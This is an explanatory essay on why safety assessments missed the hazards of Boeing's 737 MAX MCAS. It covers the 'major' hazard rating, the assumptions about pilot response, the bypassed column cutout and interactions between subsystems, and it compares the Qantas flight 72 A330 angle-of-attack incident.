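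Stricter checks on the code would probably not have prevented the crashes either, because level A software built to the same requirements would have given the same commands. The loss of independent validation mattered more, because such validation might have led someone to question the requirements. The severity class decides how closely people examine the requirements, but it rests on assumptions about the function and the pilots that this examination is supposed to test. If those assumptions are too optimistic, people examine the requirements less closely and are less likely to find the mistake.

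### Code that fails and code that does the wrong thing

Software can contribute to an accident in three different ways, and the methods are not equally good at finding them.

| Problem | FMEA and fault trees | DO-178C | ARP4754 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code breaks its requirement | Can show the effect, but rarely the mistake | Main purpose | Checks the finished system |
| The code meets a wrong requirement | Can find it if a part failure exposes it | Largely outside its scope | Can find it through validation |
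| Correct functions are unsafe together | Can find it if a failure starts the sequence and the analysis follows it across systems | Largely outside its scope | Can find it through analysis of the whole aircraft |

The missing AOA DISAGREE alert on most MAX aircraft belongs in the first row. Development assurance should catch this kind of mistake, but it missed this one before delivery.

Thomas illustrates a wrong requirement with an example from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator lamp suggested that a relief valve had closed when it was stuck open. The lamp worked as designed, but it was not designed to show the valve's actual position. Such equipment is unsafe because of what its designers intended it to do.

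*Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020) studied accidents in which problems spread from one system to another. It found that downstream systems typically reacted to bad data exactly as designed. Wilkinson and colleagues think standards such as DO-178C "do not apply" here, because each component meets its requirements. Two systems may also interpret the same data differently. For example, one may mark a value as valid because the sensor has power, while another treats "valid" as meaning accurate.

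One of their cases involved a Qantas Airbus A330 in 2008, ten years before the Lion Air crash. A faulty air data unit sent spikes of false AOA data to the flight control system, which abruptly pitched the nose down. The crew recovered and landed, but 53 people went to hospital, 12 of them with serious injuries. Wilkinson and colleagues say the accident may also point to a design error, because the flight control system did not adequately check whether the AOA data were reasonable.

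MCAS belongs mainly in the second row of the table, because its code met a requirement that allowed one false reading to cause repeated nose-down trim. It also partly fits the third row, because the vane that gave the false reading also set off misleading alerts and displays while MCAS was moving the tail. Thomas argues that failure-based methods overlook accidents in which every part works as required. This is one reason he prefers STPA, which looks for unsafe commands. But on the MAX a faulty vane reading started the sequence, so an FMEA could have exposed the weakness, as KNKT concluded.

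*The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* (Appicharla, 2023) quotes Daniels and Tudor (2022), who also conclude that the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly and that the requirements were at fault. They recommend writing requirements in formal languages, so that tools can check them for gaps and contradictions. Appicharla objects that this leaves out the human and organizational decisions behind the requirements. The objection is strong here because a rule to trim the nose down when the reading is high contains no contradiction. A tool could have exposed the danger only if someone had first specified that the reading might be false, or that the aircraft must remain controllable if it was.

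### How far the defense goes

Defenders of development assurance can point out that airliners have relied on software for decades, with very few fatal crashes, if any, traced to code that failed to meet its requirements. Analysts using traditional methods also do not need to list every possible bug. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns of dangerous wind changes. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the warning. Boeing likewise identified unwanted MCAS activation as a failure condition without knowing every possible cause, but then rated the effect as less severe than it was.

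But by the same arithmetic as before, 100 million flight hours without a dangerous error can support a claim of no better than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous errors per hour, which is 30 times the catastrophic limit. That claim holds only while the program and its use stay the same, and MCAS in its expanded form was new. The record also includes flights like the Qantas one, on which pilots recovered from what the automation had done.

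Another defense is that the standards already require engineers to question requirements. The FAA says development assurance should show that requirements are complete and correct, including those that manage interactions between systems. By that measure, Boeing's work on MCAS fell short. An international panel that the FAA commissioned in 2019 found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function", as AviationNews.eu reported.

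The review of the redesigned MCAS supports this defense. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the board called for an audit of Boeing's development assurance process. It also asked for further analysis and tests, including a top-down assessment or an equivalent, of how MCAS worked with the trim system and the spoilers (panels on top of the wings). Engineers could therefore do this kind of analysis within the existing system.

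However, engineers can count the statements of code that their tests have run, but the standards offer no similar measure of whether the requirements are complete. The original MCAS logic relied on pilots to trim the aircraft fully back after each activation. The people who wrote and reviewed the requirements needed to ask whether pilots would do this, because no test of the code could show it.

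## Why did Boeing rate an unwanted MCAS activation as only a major hazard?

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" because it expected pilots to notice the moving stabilizer within seconds, trim the aircraft back and, if the movement continued, switch off the trim motor. It checked this in a simulator, but without most of the alerts that a failed angle-of-attack vane would set off. Boeing kept the rating when it later allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer about four times as far.

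Several investigations have reconstructed the assessment from Boeing's records. The NTSB reviewed parts of the safety assessment and questioned Boeing about it. In 2019 the FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, which published its findings as *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic staff in the US House of Representatives collected about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others for *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

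### The ratings

Boeing first assessed MCAS in late 2012, when the function worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. The engineers distinguished between the normal flight envelope, which covers everyday flying, and the wider operational envelope, which airliners seldom enter. They gave four main ratings:

| Failure condition | Flight envelope | Rating |
|---|---|---|
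| MCAS moves the stabilizer to the limit of its authority when it should not | Normal | Major |
| MCAS moves the stabilizer as far as a three-second runaway would | Normal | Major |
| The stabilizer runs until the pilot stops it, during a wind-up turn | Operational | Hazardous |
| MCAS fails to act when needed | Any | Minor |

A wind-up turn is a test maneuver in which the pilot keeps tightening a turn, which raises the angle of attack. Boeing added MCAS so that the 737 MAX would meet the handling rules in such maneuvers.

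The two "major" conditions, which Satcom Guru quotes from KNKT's report, began as small stabilizer movements. The first was 0.6 degrees. The pilots' thumb switches move the stabilizer at 0.2 degrees per second with the flaps up, so a three-second runaway at that rate is also 0.6 degrees. At the faster MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees per second, a three-second runaway is about 0.8 degrees.

### Four assumptions and three conclusions

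Boeing told the NTSB that it had made these assumptions about pilots:

1. They readily recognize an uncommanded input and can counter it by moving the controls in the usual direction, without a special procedure.
2. They do not need exceptional skill or strength to do so.
3. They act immediately to relieve heavier control forces, by trimming again or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
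4. They follow the procedures they have memorized in training to deal with the failure.

In a 2019 presentation, Boeing said the "major" rating rested on three conclusions:

1. Pilots would readily recognize unintended stabilizer movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column.
2. They could return to steady, level flight with the column alone or with trim.
3. If nose-down trim continued, they would recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow the checklist for it.

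This reasoning is plausible for one small movement, because a pilot who only pulled on the column could probably hold the nose up against 0.6 degrees of trim.

The third assumption matters much more when MCAS activates repeatedly. If the pilot uses trim to fully reverse each activation, the next one starts from the same position and is no worse than the first. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing drew this conclusion and so did not treat repeated activation as a separate, more serious hazard. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the captain only partly countered the first activation.

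Boeing also took "immediately" to mean within four seconds. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allows one second to recognize a malfunction and three more to react, though the panel could find no study that supported these times. In four seconds, MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing expected a pilot to overcome this without difficulty.

### What the simulator test left out

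Boeing's pilots evaluated the hazards in a full-motion engineering simulator. Engineers made the stabilizer move at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS activation, either during a wind-up turn or in level flight. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop, then tried to recover.

Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the response to an unwanted activation whatever the cause. The engineers therefore moved the stabilizer directly and did not simulate a false AOA reading. As a result, the stick shaker did not activate and the IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE alerts did not appear. The NTSB did not find these effects in the stabilizer trim safety assessment either.

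Boeing's approach had some basis in the method, since a functional hazard assessment (FHA) can leave causes for later. But the severity class also depends on the pilots' workload, which depends in turn on what else the same fault does in the cockpit. The simulator pilots had only three signs to interpret, the same three as in Boeing's first conclusion, and all of them pointed to the stabilizer. The test could show that pilots recognize a moving stabilizer when nothing else is wrong, but not that they would recognize it after a vane failure.

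A specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, might have objected. But according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, nobody had marked MCAS as needing that kind of scrutiny, so Boeing designed no human factors tests for it. Satcom Guru, whose author has worked on aircraft design changes, describes a more general weakness of such tests. If engineers script the steps that lead to a pass and the pilots follow them, the test will pass, and the engineers can cite it to support their assumptions.

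### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

One simulator result did cast doubt on the assumptions. On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about recent trials of a stabilizer runaway during a wind-up turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, had reacted in about four seconds. The other had taken more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches and had found the result "catastrophic" because the aircraft gained too much speed to recover.

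The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained the email, in which the engineer asked how to rate the condition. Boeing chose to rate it hazardous, which meant relying on pilots' training and knowledge for a quick response. The alternative in the email was to "step up to catastrophic", on the assumption that some pilots would not recognize the problem in time.

Six versions of an internal document, issued between 2015 and 2018, repeated both the typical reaction time of four seconds and the catastrophic result after ten seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorized to do certification work for the FAA prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of these documents. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the result, and Boeing could not find a record of sharing the documents, though no rule specifically required it to share them. The chief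 project engineer, who had approved the MCAS design, told committee staff that he learned of the result only while preparing for their interview in 2020.

This result came from one pilot in one maneuver outside the normal envelope, so it does not prove that the "major" rating for level flight was wrong. But that rating also depended on a quick response, and in this case a delay of about six seconds made the outcome catastrophic rather than hazardous. Boeing had reason to find out how often pilots would be that slow, or to change the design so that a slow response mattered less.

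### The change of March 2016

The program's leaders approved the low-speed version of MCAS on 30 March 2016. The limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to Boeing's requirements documents, which the committee cites.

The change made the pilot's reaction time much more important. The table shows how far one activation moves the stabilizer, at 0.27 degrees per second, if the pilot does not intervene before the time given.

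| Version | Time to reach the limit | Movement after 4 seconds | Movement after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, limit 0.6 degrees | 2.2 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 0.6 degrees |
| Low speed, limit 2.5 degrees | 9.3 seconds | 1.1 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

With the new version of MCAS, a pilot who took ten seconds to respond faced more than twice as much trim as one who took four. A slower response did not increase the trim in the original version, because the stabilizer stopped moving in less than four seconds.

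The evidence on what Boeing reassessed is mixed. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in the motion simulator after the change, and that Boeing kept the classification. The requirements document that KNKT cites also mentions engineering analysis. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the system safety assessment (SSA) beyond Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

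These accounts are compatible if Boeing's pilots repeated the simulator evaluation but the engineers did not include it in the formal safety assessment. Boeing said that high speed remained the critical case. This is reasonable for a single activation, because the same stabilizer movement has more effect at high speed. It does not cover several activations of 2.5 degrees each, unless the pilot trims fully back after every one.

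### Questions from Boeing's own engineers

Some engineers asked about both weaknesses before certification. In December 2015, an engineer authorized to act for the FAA asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether there was some check. There was no check, and Boeing did not change the design.

On 13 June 2016, MCAS repeatedly opposed a test pilot's attempts to trim during a low-speed maneuver. The concern faded in the emails that followed, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published in part. One engineer asked what would happen with a faulty angle-of-attack reading, and a colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that the repeated trimming was not a safety matter, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

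At a meeting on 22 June, the participants agreed to raise the AOA threshold so that MCAS would no longer interfere in that maneuver. They also discussed a falsely high AOA reading. According to the minutes, they concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to the failure, that MCAS was "small in comparison", and that they did not need to redesign it. They therefore knew that a bad vane would trigger other systems besides MCAS, but they took this as a reason to worry less about MCAS and did not ask how the combination would affect the pilots.

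Boeing later told the committee that its technical experts and pilots had considered repeated activation and concluded that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques. In a presentation to the FAA in December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing said the group had judged repeated activation no worse than a single one. Boeing also said that the reasons were in a meeting email and not in the formal certification records.

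Familiarity may have made the engineers less cautious. The panel reports that they did not regard MCAS as new, partly because Boeing had already fitted a function of that name to a military tanker based on the 767. But the tanker's version had three protections that the MAX version lacked: it used at least two AOA sensors, could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the column.

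### What the FAA was told

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. In a 2020 letter to the committee, Boeing said its employees had repeatedly described the function to regulators by name and called it new. Boeing also said it had told the FAA "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version during flight tests. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the new speed range.

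The formal documents were much less clear. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed expansion. The description of MCAS was spread over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. FAA engineers could not have learned from these documents which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. They received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and it came too late to influence the design. The details and some important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

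Cost and training goals affected how Boeing presented MCAS. One of the program's main aims was to let pilots of the previous 737 fly the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, a group of employees warned that if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function, there might be "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which was technically correct. That decision cannot explain the original ratings, since Boeing first assessed MCAS in 2012, but it made a reassessment less likely. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA had not emphasized MCAS in its review because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions.

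On the morning that Boeing's leaders approved the stronger MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA to ask for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, writing that it operated only far outside the normal envelope. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it either. Boeing could still argue that pilots trained for a runaway stabilizer, whatever its cause, but pilots would now have to recognize one caused by a function that their manual did not describe.

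The FAA also gave up its own review of the safety assessments late in the process. It had kept the right to approve the two that covered MCAS, but in December 2016 it delegated approval of one to Boeing's authorized staff. In January 2017 it rejected a revision of the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated the final approval to Boeing. It certified the aircraft two months later. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers for all of the company's programs, while the Boeing organization that did the delegated work had about 1,500 people.

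The panel believes that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, although this cannot be proven. Its reason is that MCAS used the stabilizer to change how the column felt, a purpose the rules had not anticipated. FAA specialists who understood this would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which could have shown that the stabilizer might overpower the elevators.

### What each rating would have required

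Boeing assumed that a vane would give a false reading about 10⁻⁵ times per hour, according to Satcom Guru. The table compares this rate with the limit under each rating.

| Rating of unwanted activation | Allowed rate per hour | Is one vane at 10⁻⁵ acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | Yes, just |
| Hazardous, as Boeing calculated it for the operational envelope | 10⁻⁴ | Yes, with a factor of 10 to spare |
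| Hazardous, without that adjustment | 10⁻⁷ | No, 100 times too high |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | No, because a single failure may not cause it |

The second row shows why the "hazardous" rating for wind-up turns did not lead to a second sensor. Boeing assumed that the aircraft would be in the operational envelope only a thousandth of the time. MCAS could therefore malfunction up to 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ times per hour, and activations there would still meet the hazardous limit. As Satcom Guru points out, this is ten times looser than the limit for the less severe "major" hazard.

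The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the factor of a thousand comes from a method for choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation. The multiplication is valid if malfunctions are independent of whether the aircraft is in normal flight. But it does not reduce the risk in normal flight, where only the "major" rating limited the malfunction rate. Both accident aircraft were in normal flight when MCAS first activated.

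Satcom Guru argues that a "hazardous" rating in normal flight would have required two sensors and two separate hardware paths. At the failure rate Boeing assumed, that rating would at least have ruled out relying on a single vane. However, Satcom Guru estimates the actual rate at around 10⁻⁷, based on about 30 false high readings in 18 years across many Boeing models. Boeing might have used that record to argue that one vane was just reliable enough. Only a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a single vane regardless of its reliability.

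Boeing could have compared the two vanes without exceeding its limits for the loss of MCAS. As in the earlier example with two sensors, MCAS would be lost about 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. Boeing had rated that loss as minor and set a limit of 10⁻³ per hour, which is 50 times higher.

### Did Boeing follow the guidance?

Boeing's main defense is that its assumptions followed FAA guidance and that it uses them for the flight controls of all its models. The NTSB agrees that the assumptions were consistent with the FAA's rules on control systems and with its flight test guide, which tells manufacturers to assume that pilots will act immediately to relieve heavy control forces. A draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency, but no breach of the rules. The assumptions also had a good record. Satcom Guru notes that Boeing had relied for about 60 years, starting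 with the 707, on pilots to stop a runaway stabilizer.

That record came from aircraft on which pulling back on the column stopped a nose-down runaway. MCAS overrode this safeguard, so the pilot also had to use the trim switches or cutout switches. Satcom Guru argues that this change alone should have raised the rating to hazardous. At the very least, Boeing could no longer treat experience with the older aircraft as evidence for the new one.

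The guidance lets manufacturers assume that the crew will respond correctly partly because, as the NTSB points out, manufacturers must also show that their controls and warnings minimize crew errors. The rule on system safety also requires them to analyze the warnings the crew will receive and the action the crew must take. Boeing's simulator test did not include the warnings that a false AOA reading would cause. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing had also combined parts of several FAA circulars without following any one of them completely, and the FAA had not formally recorded its agreement to this.

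Boeing's own instructions for safe design called for engineers to try to remove a hazard, or protect against it with design features or warnings, before relying on pilots. The panel found that Boeing had not done this for MCAS. KNKT also criticized the system's reliance on a single sensor. These criticisms are stronger than the objection that the accident pilots did not respond as expected, because Boeing could have addressed both problems before either crash.

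The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames both Boeing's design work and the FAA's oversight. It argues that if an aircraft can comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules need to be fixed. Defending the rating as compliant therefore shifts part of the responsibility to the FAA without showing that the rating was sound. In 2001, an expert group recommended updating the system safety rule and its guidance, but the FAA had still not done so when it certified the MAX 16 years later.

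## Why did the assessment miss the interactions between subsystems?

Boeing assessed an unwanted MCAS activation as a stabilizer problem, but the crews of both accident flights faced several problems at once, all caused by the same vane. According to the blog Satcom Guru, Boeing's engineers had considered every hazard that the Lion Air crew encountered and had stated their assumptions openly. The blog criticizes them for treating each hazard separately, which it calls "stove-pipe reasoning".

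### How one false reading spread

The air data computer calculates speed and altitude from the air pressure at openings in the aircraft's skin. That pressure changes slightly with the angle of attack, so the computer uses the angle-of-attack reading to correct for it. A false reading produces a wrong correction, which is why the speed and altitude on the captain's display did not match those on the first officer's on the accident flights.

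The stall warning computer reacts to the same reading. It starts the stick shaker, distorts the minimum speed marked on the captain's display, and activates the elevator feel shift, which makes the column much harder to pull to discourage the pilot from raising the nose further.

If the reading also activates MCAS, the pilot has to hold the nose up with a column that the feel shift has already made heavier. These responses support one another in a real stall, when the pilot should lower the nose, but if the reading is false they all work against a pilot who is trying to climb.

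The table gives Satcom Guru's view of how serious these effects are, separately and together.

| Effect of the false reading | Severity |
|---|---|
| Speed and altitude disagree | Major |
| False stall warning, with stick shaker and heavier column | Major |
| Unwanted MCAS activation | Major, as Boeing rated it |
| Wrong speed and altitude plus false stall warning | Probably hazardous |
| All of these, with repeated MCAS activation | Catastrophic |

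If the three major hazards had unrelated causes and each occurred once in 100,000 hours, all three would coincide about once in 10¹⁵ hours. But one faulty vane can cause all three, so at the failure rate Boeing assumed, they occur together about once in 100,000 hours.

### Why no document contained the whole effect

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing did not perform an integrated safety assessment of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing spread the analysis over several documents and reused parts of the assessment for the previous 737. The panel expected someone to analyze the whole function, including its inputs and the parts that had not changed. It did not object to the number of documents, and it would not expect a separate safety assessment for every flight control function.

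In fault tree analysis, the same part can appear in several analyses without anyone adding up its effects. *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Rose, 2024) presents fragments of two trees. The unwanted event in the first is misleading speed and altitude on both sides of the cockpit, and its causes include a faulty left AOA vane. The second concerns an autopilot malfunction at low altitude and includes a false signal that MCAS is engaged. A fault tree contains only the causes of its own unwanted event, so an engineer could complete the first tree correctly without considering how the vane affects the stabilizer.

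Each system team at Boeing designed its own system and assessed its safety, and the panel could not identify an independent group that coordinated the results. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots to judge how the systems worked together. The pilots needed complete information from the engineers to do this well, but that information was scattered.

Boeing's single and multiple failure analysis was meant to follow failures from one system to another. For angle of attack, it covered only what Boeing regarded as the worst case, in which one vane fails completely and the other gives a false reading. Boeing had already rated that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS.

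The worst case sets an upper limit on how bad the outcome can be, but it gives little information about how often a bad outcome will happen. At the failure rate Boeing assumed, one vane fails about 100,000 times as often as both fail independently in the same hour, and MCAS made the single-vane failure more dangerous. Boeing kept the analysis internal, although the European regulator, EASA, had recommended including it in the certification evidence.

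### The safeguard that MCAS bypassed

On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop a nose-down stabilizer runaway without recognizing it as one. Pilots pull back on the column when the nose drops, and this movement triggered a cutout that interrupted the trim. The stabilizer therefore stopped close to where it had been when the pilot reacted.

On earlier 737 models, pulling back on the control column cut out automatic nose-down movement of the stabilizer. MCAS bypassed this cutout, so pulling back could raise the nose briefly but did not stop the stabilizer. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the captain was pulling hard during the first MCAS command, and the stabilizer still moved the full 2.5 degrees. On an earlier model, a pilot who reacted after one second would have faced a much smaller movement.

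One of the fragments that Rose presents shows why this change matters so much in a fault tree. The tree has a branch for a stabilizer runaway that the column cutout does not stop. An AND gate joins two events: an undetected runaway, and a failure of the cutout to interrupt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a runaway occurs 10⁻⁵ times per hour and that the cutout fails to stop one runaway in 100,000. If the two events are independent, the branch gives:

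10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is ten times better than the limit for a catastrophic condition. But if a false AOA reading activates MCAS, the same reading starts the trim and bypasses the cutout. The probability that the cutout fails to stop the movement is then 1:

10⁻⁵ × 1 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

The result is 100,000 times higher, although neither the vane nor the cutout has become less reliable. The US National Academies note that dependence between failures usually increases the risk.

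The people who built the tree evidently knew that the MCAS signal mattered, since they included false MCAS signals, one of them caused by bad inputs. The fragment also includes a probability below 10⁻⁹. Boeing itself put the rate of false vane readings at 10⁻⁵ per hour, so a branch that needs only one such reading cannot be that improbable.

Satcom Guru argues that the cutout had protected the 737 from a weakness in the older speed trim system, which, like MCAS, relied on a single channel. The 757 and 747-400 versions of that system used two inputs and two processors. The 737 version had worked for more than 30 years without significant trouble because pilots could stop it by moving the column. Boeing built MCAS into the single-channel system and removed the protection that had made a single channel tolerable.

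### The wheel that became too hard to turn

The runaway stabilizer procedure requires pilots to turn the trim wheel by hand. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the force needed rises with the aircraft's speed and with how far the stabilizer is out of trim. Pilots who respond late may be unable to turn the wheel, because the stabilizer has had longer to move and the aircraft may have gained speed in a descent.

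The order of the pilots' actions therefore matters. If they first use the thumb switches to bring the aircraft back into trim and then cut the power, the wheel needs only small adjustments. If they cut the power first, they lose the motor while the aircraft is still out of trim. Boeing's assumptions and tests treated the thumb switches as the main way to stop a runaway, but the panel thought the checklist should put more emphasis on using them before the cutout switches. It also wanted the assessment to allow for pilots who did these steps in the wrong order.

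Boeing had shown that the MAX handled acceptably with the stabilizer 0.6 degrees too far nose-down. When the crew of flight 302 cut power to the electric trim, the stabilizer was 3.3 degrees further nose-down than its takeoff setting, and the first officer could not move it by hand.

Members of the panel who used Boeing's engineering simulator found that it did not reproduce the forces on the manual trim wheel, so a test in it would not have exposed the problem. Boeing had used this type of simulator to evaluate unwanted MCAS activation. The pilots could therefore judge whether the column was too heavy, but they could not judge the force needed to turn the wheel.

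### A limit on each command but not on the total

Each use of the thumb switches reset MCAS, so its 2.5-degree limit applied to each command rather than to the total. Without the reset, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer only once. When the pilot countered one command, the reset allowed another, and this repeated as long as the angle-of-attack reading stayed high.

Suppose that each command moves the stabilizer m degrees nose-down and the pilot restores c degrees after it. Just after command number n, the total nose-down movement is:

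n × m − (n − 1) × c

If c equals m, the total is always m, however often MCAS activates. Boeing assumed this when it judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one. But if the pilot restores only 2 of every 2.5 degrees, the sixth command brings the total to 6 × 2.5 − 5 × 2 = 5 degrees. An aircraft that started at 5 units is then at the nose-down limit. At the MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees per second and the pilot's rate of 0.2, with five seconds between each correction and the next command, reaching the limit takes about 2 minutes and 11 seconds. A pilot who corrects 80 percent of every movement can therefore still lose control of the aircraft.

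An ordinary fault tree is poorly suited to finding this loop. It represents only whether an event happens, so "unwanted MCAS activation" is the same event whether it happens once or twenty times. Rose points out that an analysis of such loops has to include repeated actions, their timing, and the order in which the crew and the automation act. An engineer could still have found this loop with a short table of stabilizer positions, by dropping the assumption that pilots always trim all the way back. Boeing later broke the loop by allowing MCAS to activate only once in response to a false AOA reading.

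The loop also weakens another part of the calculation, in which Boeing multiplied the malfunction rate by the small probability that the aircraft was outside normal flight. Rose asks whether a malfunction and a departure from normal flight are independent events. They are not if MCAS itself pushes the aircraft out of normal flight, as it did at the end of flight 302.

### Methods for finding shared causes

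Engineers have methods for checking whether failures that look separate share a cause. The main ones are in ARP4761, an industry guideline on safety assessment that the standards body SAE first issued in 1996. The last column of the table below shows how they apply to the MAX.

| Method | What engineers ask | What they could have found on the MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Common mode analysis | Can one fault or mistake cause both events under an AND gate? | A false AOA reading starts the trim and bypasses the column cutout |
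| Zonal safety analysis | Can equipment in one part of the aircraft damage or disturb its neighbors? | Little, because the vanes are on opposite sides of the nose |
| Particular risk analysis | What would an outside event, such as a bird strike, fire or burst tire, disable? | A bird could destroy one vane and leave the other working |

The two angle-of-attack vanes would probably have passed zonal and particular risk analyses. Engineers use these analyses mainly to check that one event cannot disable both a system and its backup, and the vanes were well separated. But MCAS used only one vane, so the separation did not protect it from the failure of that vane.

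Common mode analysis was more promising, but engineers have to know which AND gates to question. Rose notes that it can cover software errors, pilot training and manufacturing defects, but does not lead engineers step by step through questioning their assumptions about the system. An engineer who considers the column cutout an independent safeguard may see no reason to look for a link between it and the vane.

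In an aircraft-level FHA, engineers start instead with what the whole aircraft must do, such as let the pilot control its pitch, and ask how this could go wrong, whatever system is responsible. With this approach, they could have considered the heavier column, the misleading displays and the moving stabilizer as one failure condition. The process diagram in *A Call for Functional Hazard Assessment* places common-cause analysis at the aircraft level as well as within each system.

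Boeing gave the FAA an aircraft-level functional hazard assessment, but not the later assessment showing whether the finished aircraft met its requirements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was told that the authorities had agreed to this, but found no separate record of the agreement. Boeing produced the system-level hazard assessments for speed trim and the flight control computers by updating those for the previous 737. The panel had the impression that engineers used them to describe a finished design rather than to look for new hazards from MCAS.

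The vane's signal went to a known set of computers, so an engineer could have found this connection by following the signal to each one and listing everything that would happen in the cockpit, although no method can guarantee that engineers will think of every connection. Participants in Boeing's June 2016 meeting had noticed the link, but the process did not require them to follow it up.

### Old assumptions in a new aircraft

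The MAX was a derivative, meaning that its manufacturer certified it as a changed version of an existing aircraft. The manufacturer of a derivative generally has to show that the changes, and the areas they affect, comply with current rules, but does not have to reassess the rest. This saves work on parts with a long service record and lets engineers concentrate on what is new.

The AOA system fell outside this scope because Boeing had not changed the vanes and MCAS did not affect how they worked. The vanes did affect MCAS, but the rule did not cover influence in that direction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended extending the rule to "areas affecting a change". The panel also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rule when they chose the requirements for the MAX, so the gap was in the rule itself.

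The assumptions about a bad vane came from earlier aircraft too. On those models, a bad vane caused a false stall warning and wrong speed readings, and Boeing expected crews to cope. None of the false high readings that Satcom Guru found on earlier models had led to a significant incident, which supported this expectation. But Boeing could not tell from that record what crews would do when the stabilizer also started moving, and it did not do a complete workload assessment that included MCAS.

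Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737, and used this to justify keeping some older cockpit features. Similar cockpits help pilots who switch between the two models, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and some new pilots, including the first officer of flight 302, went straight to it. The reused assumptions were hard to check because Boeing recorded them in internal coordination sheets, separately from the system requirements. The panel saw no clear process for testing whether the assumptions still held as the design changed.

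### Qantas 72: a fault that passed through three sensors

A second vane would have made the MAX much safer, but extra sensors do not remove every dangerous interaction. Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, had three air data units, each supplying its own AOA value. On 7 October 2008, at 37,000 feet, one unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, and the flight control computers twice pitched the aircraft down.

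The final report on the accident, the ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), comes from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. It explains how the computers processed the values:

1. They normally used the average of AOA 1 and AOA 2, and compared all three values to check that they agreed.
2. If AOA 1 or AOA 2 differed too much from the others, they used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds.
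3. At the end of that time, they accepted the next values of AOA 1 and AOA 2 as valid.

This worked well for a single spike, which ended before the 1.2 seconds had passed. But if a second spike was present when the stored value expired, the computers accepted it. On flight 72, a spike of 50.6 degrees produced an average of 26 degrees. The computers then moved the elevators to lower the nose, which is the correct response to a dangerously high angle of attack.

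The command lasted less than two seconds, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, throwing almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured and another 39 received hospital treatment, making 51 hospital cases, compared with the 53 that Wilkinson and colleagues gave. More than 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and injuries were more common and more severe among people without belts. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

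Airbus had created the weakness while fixing another one. On a test flight in December 1991, two matching but wrong AOA values had caused the computers to reject the correct third one. Airbus redesigned the logic and added the 1.2-second storage. It then repeated its safety assessment, simulations and tests, but none of them included two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. EASA told the investigators that a regulator would not normally look closely at this kind of change.

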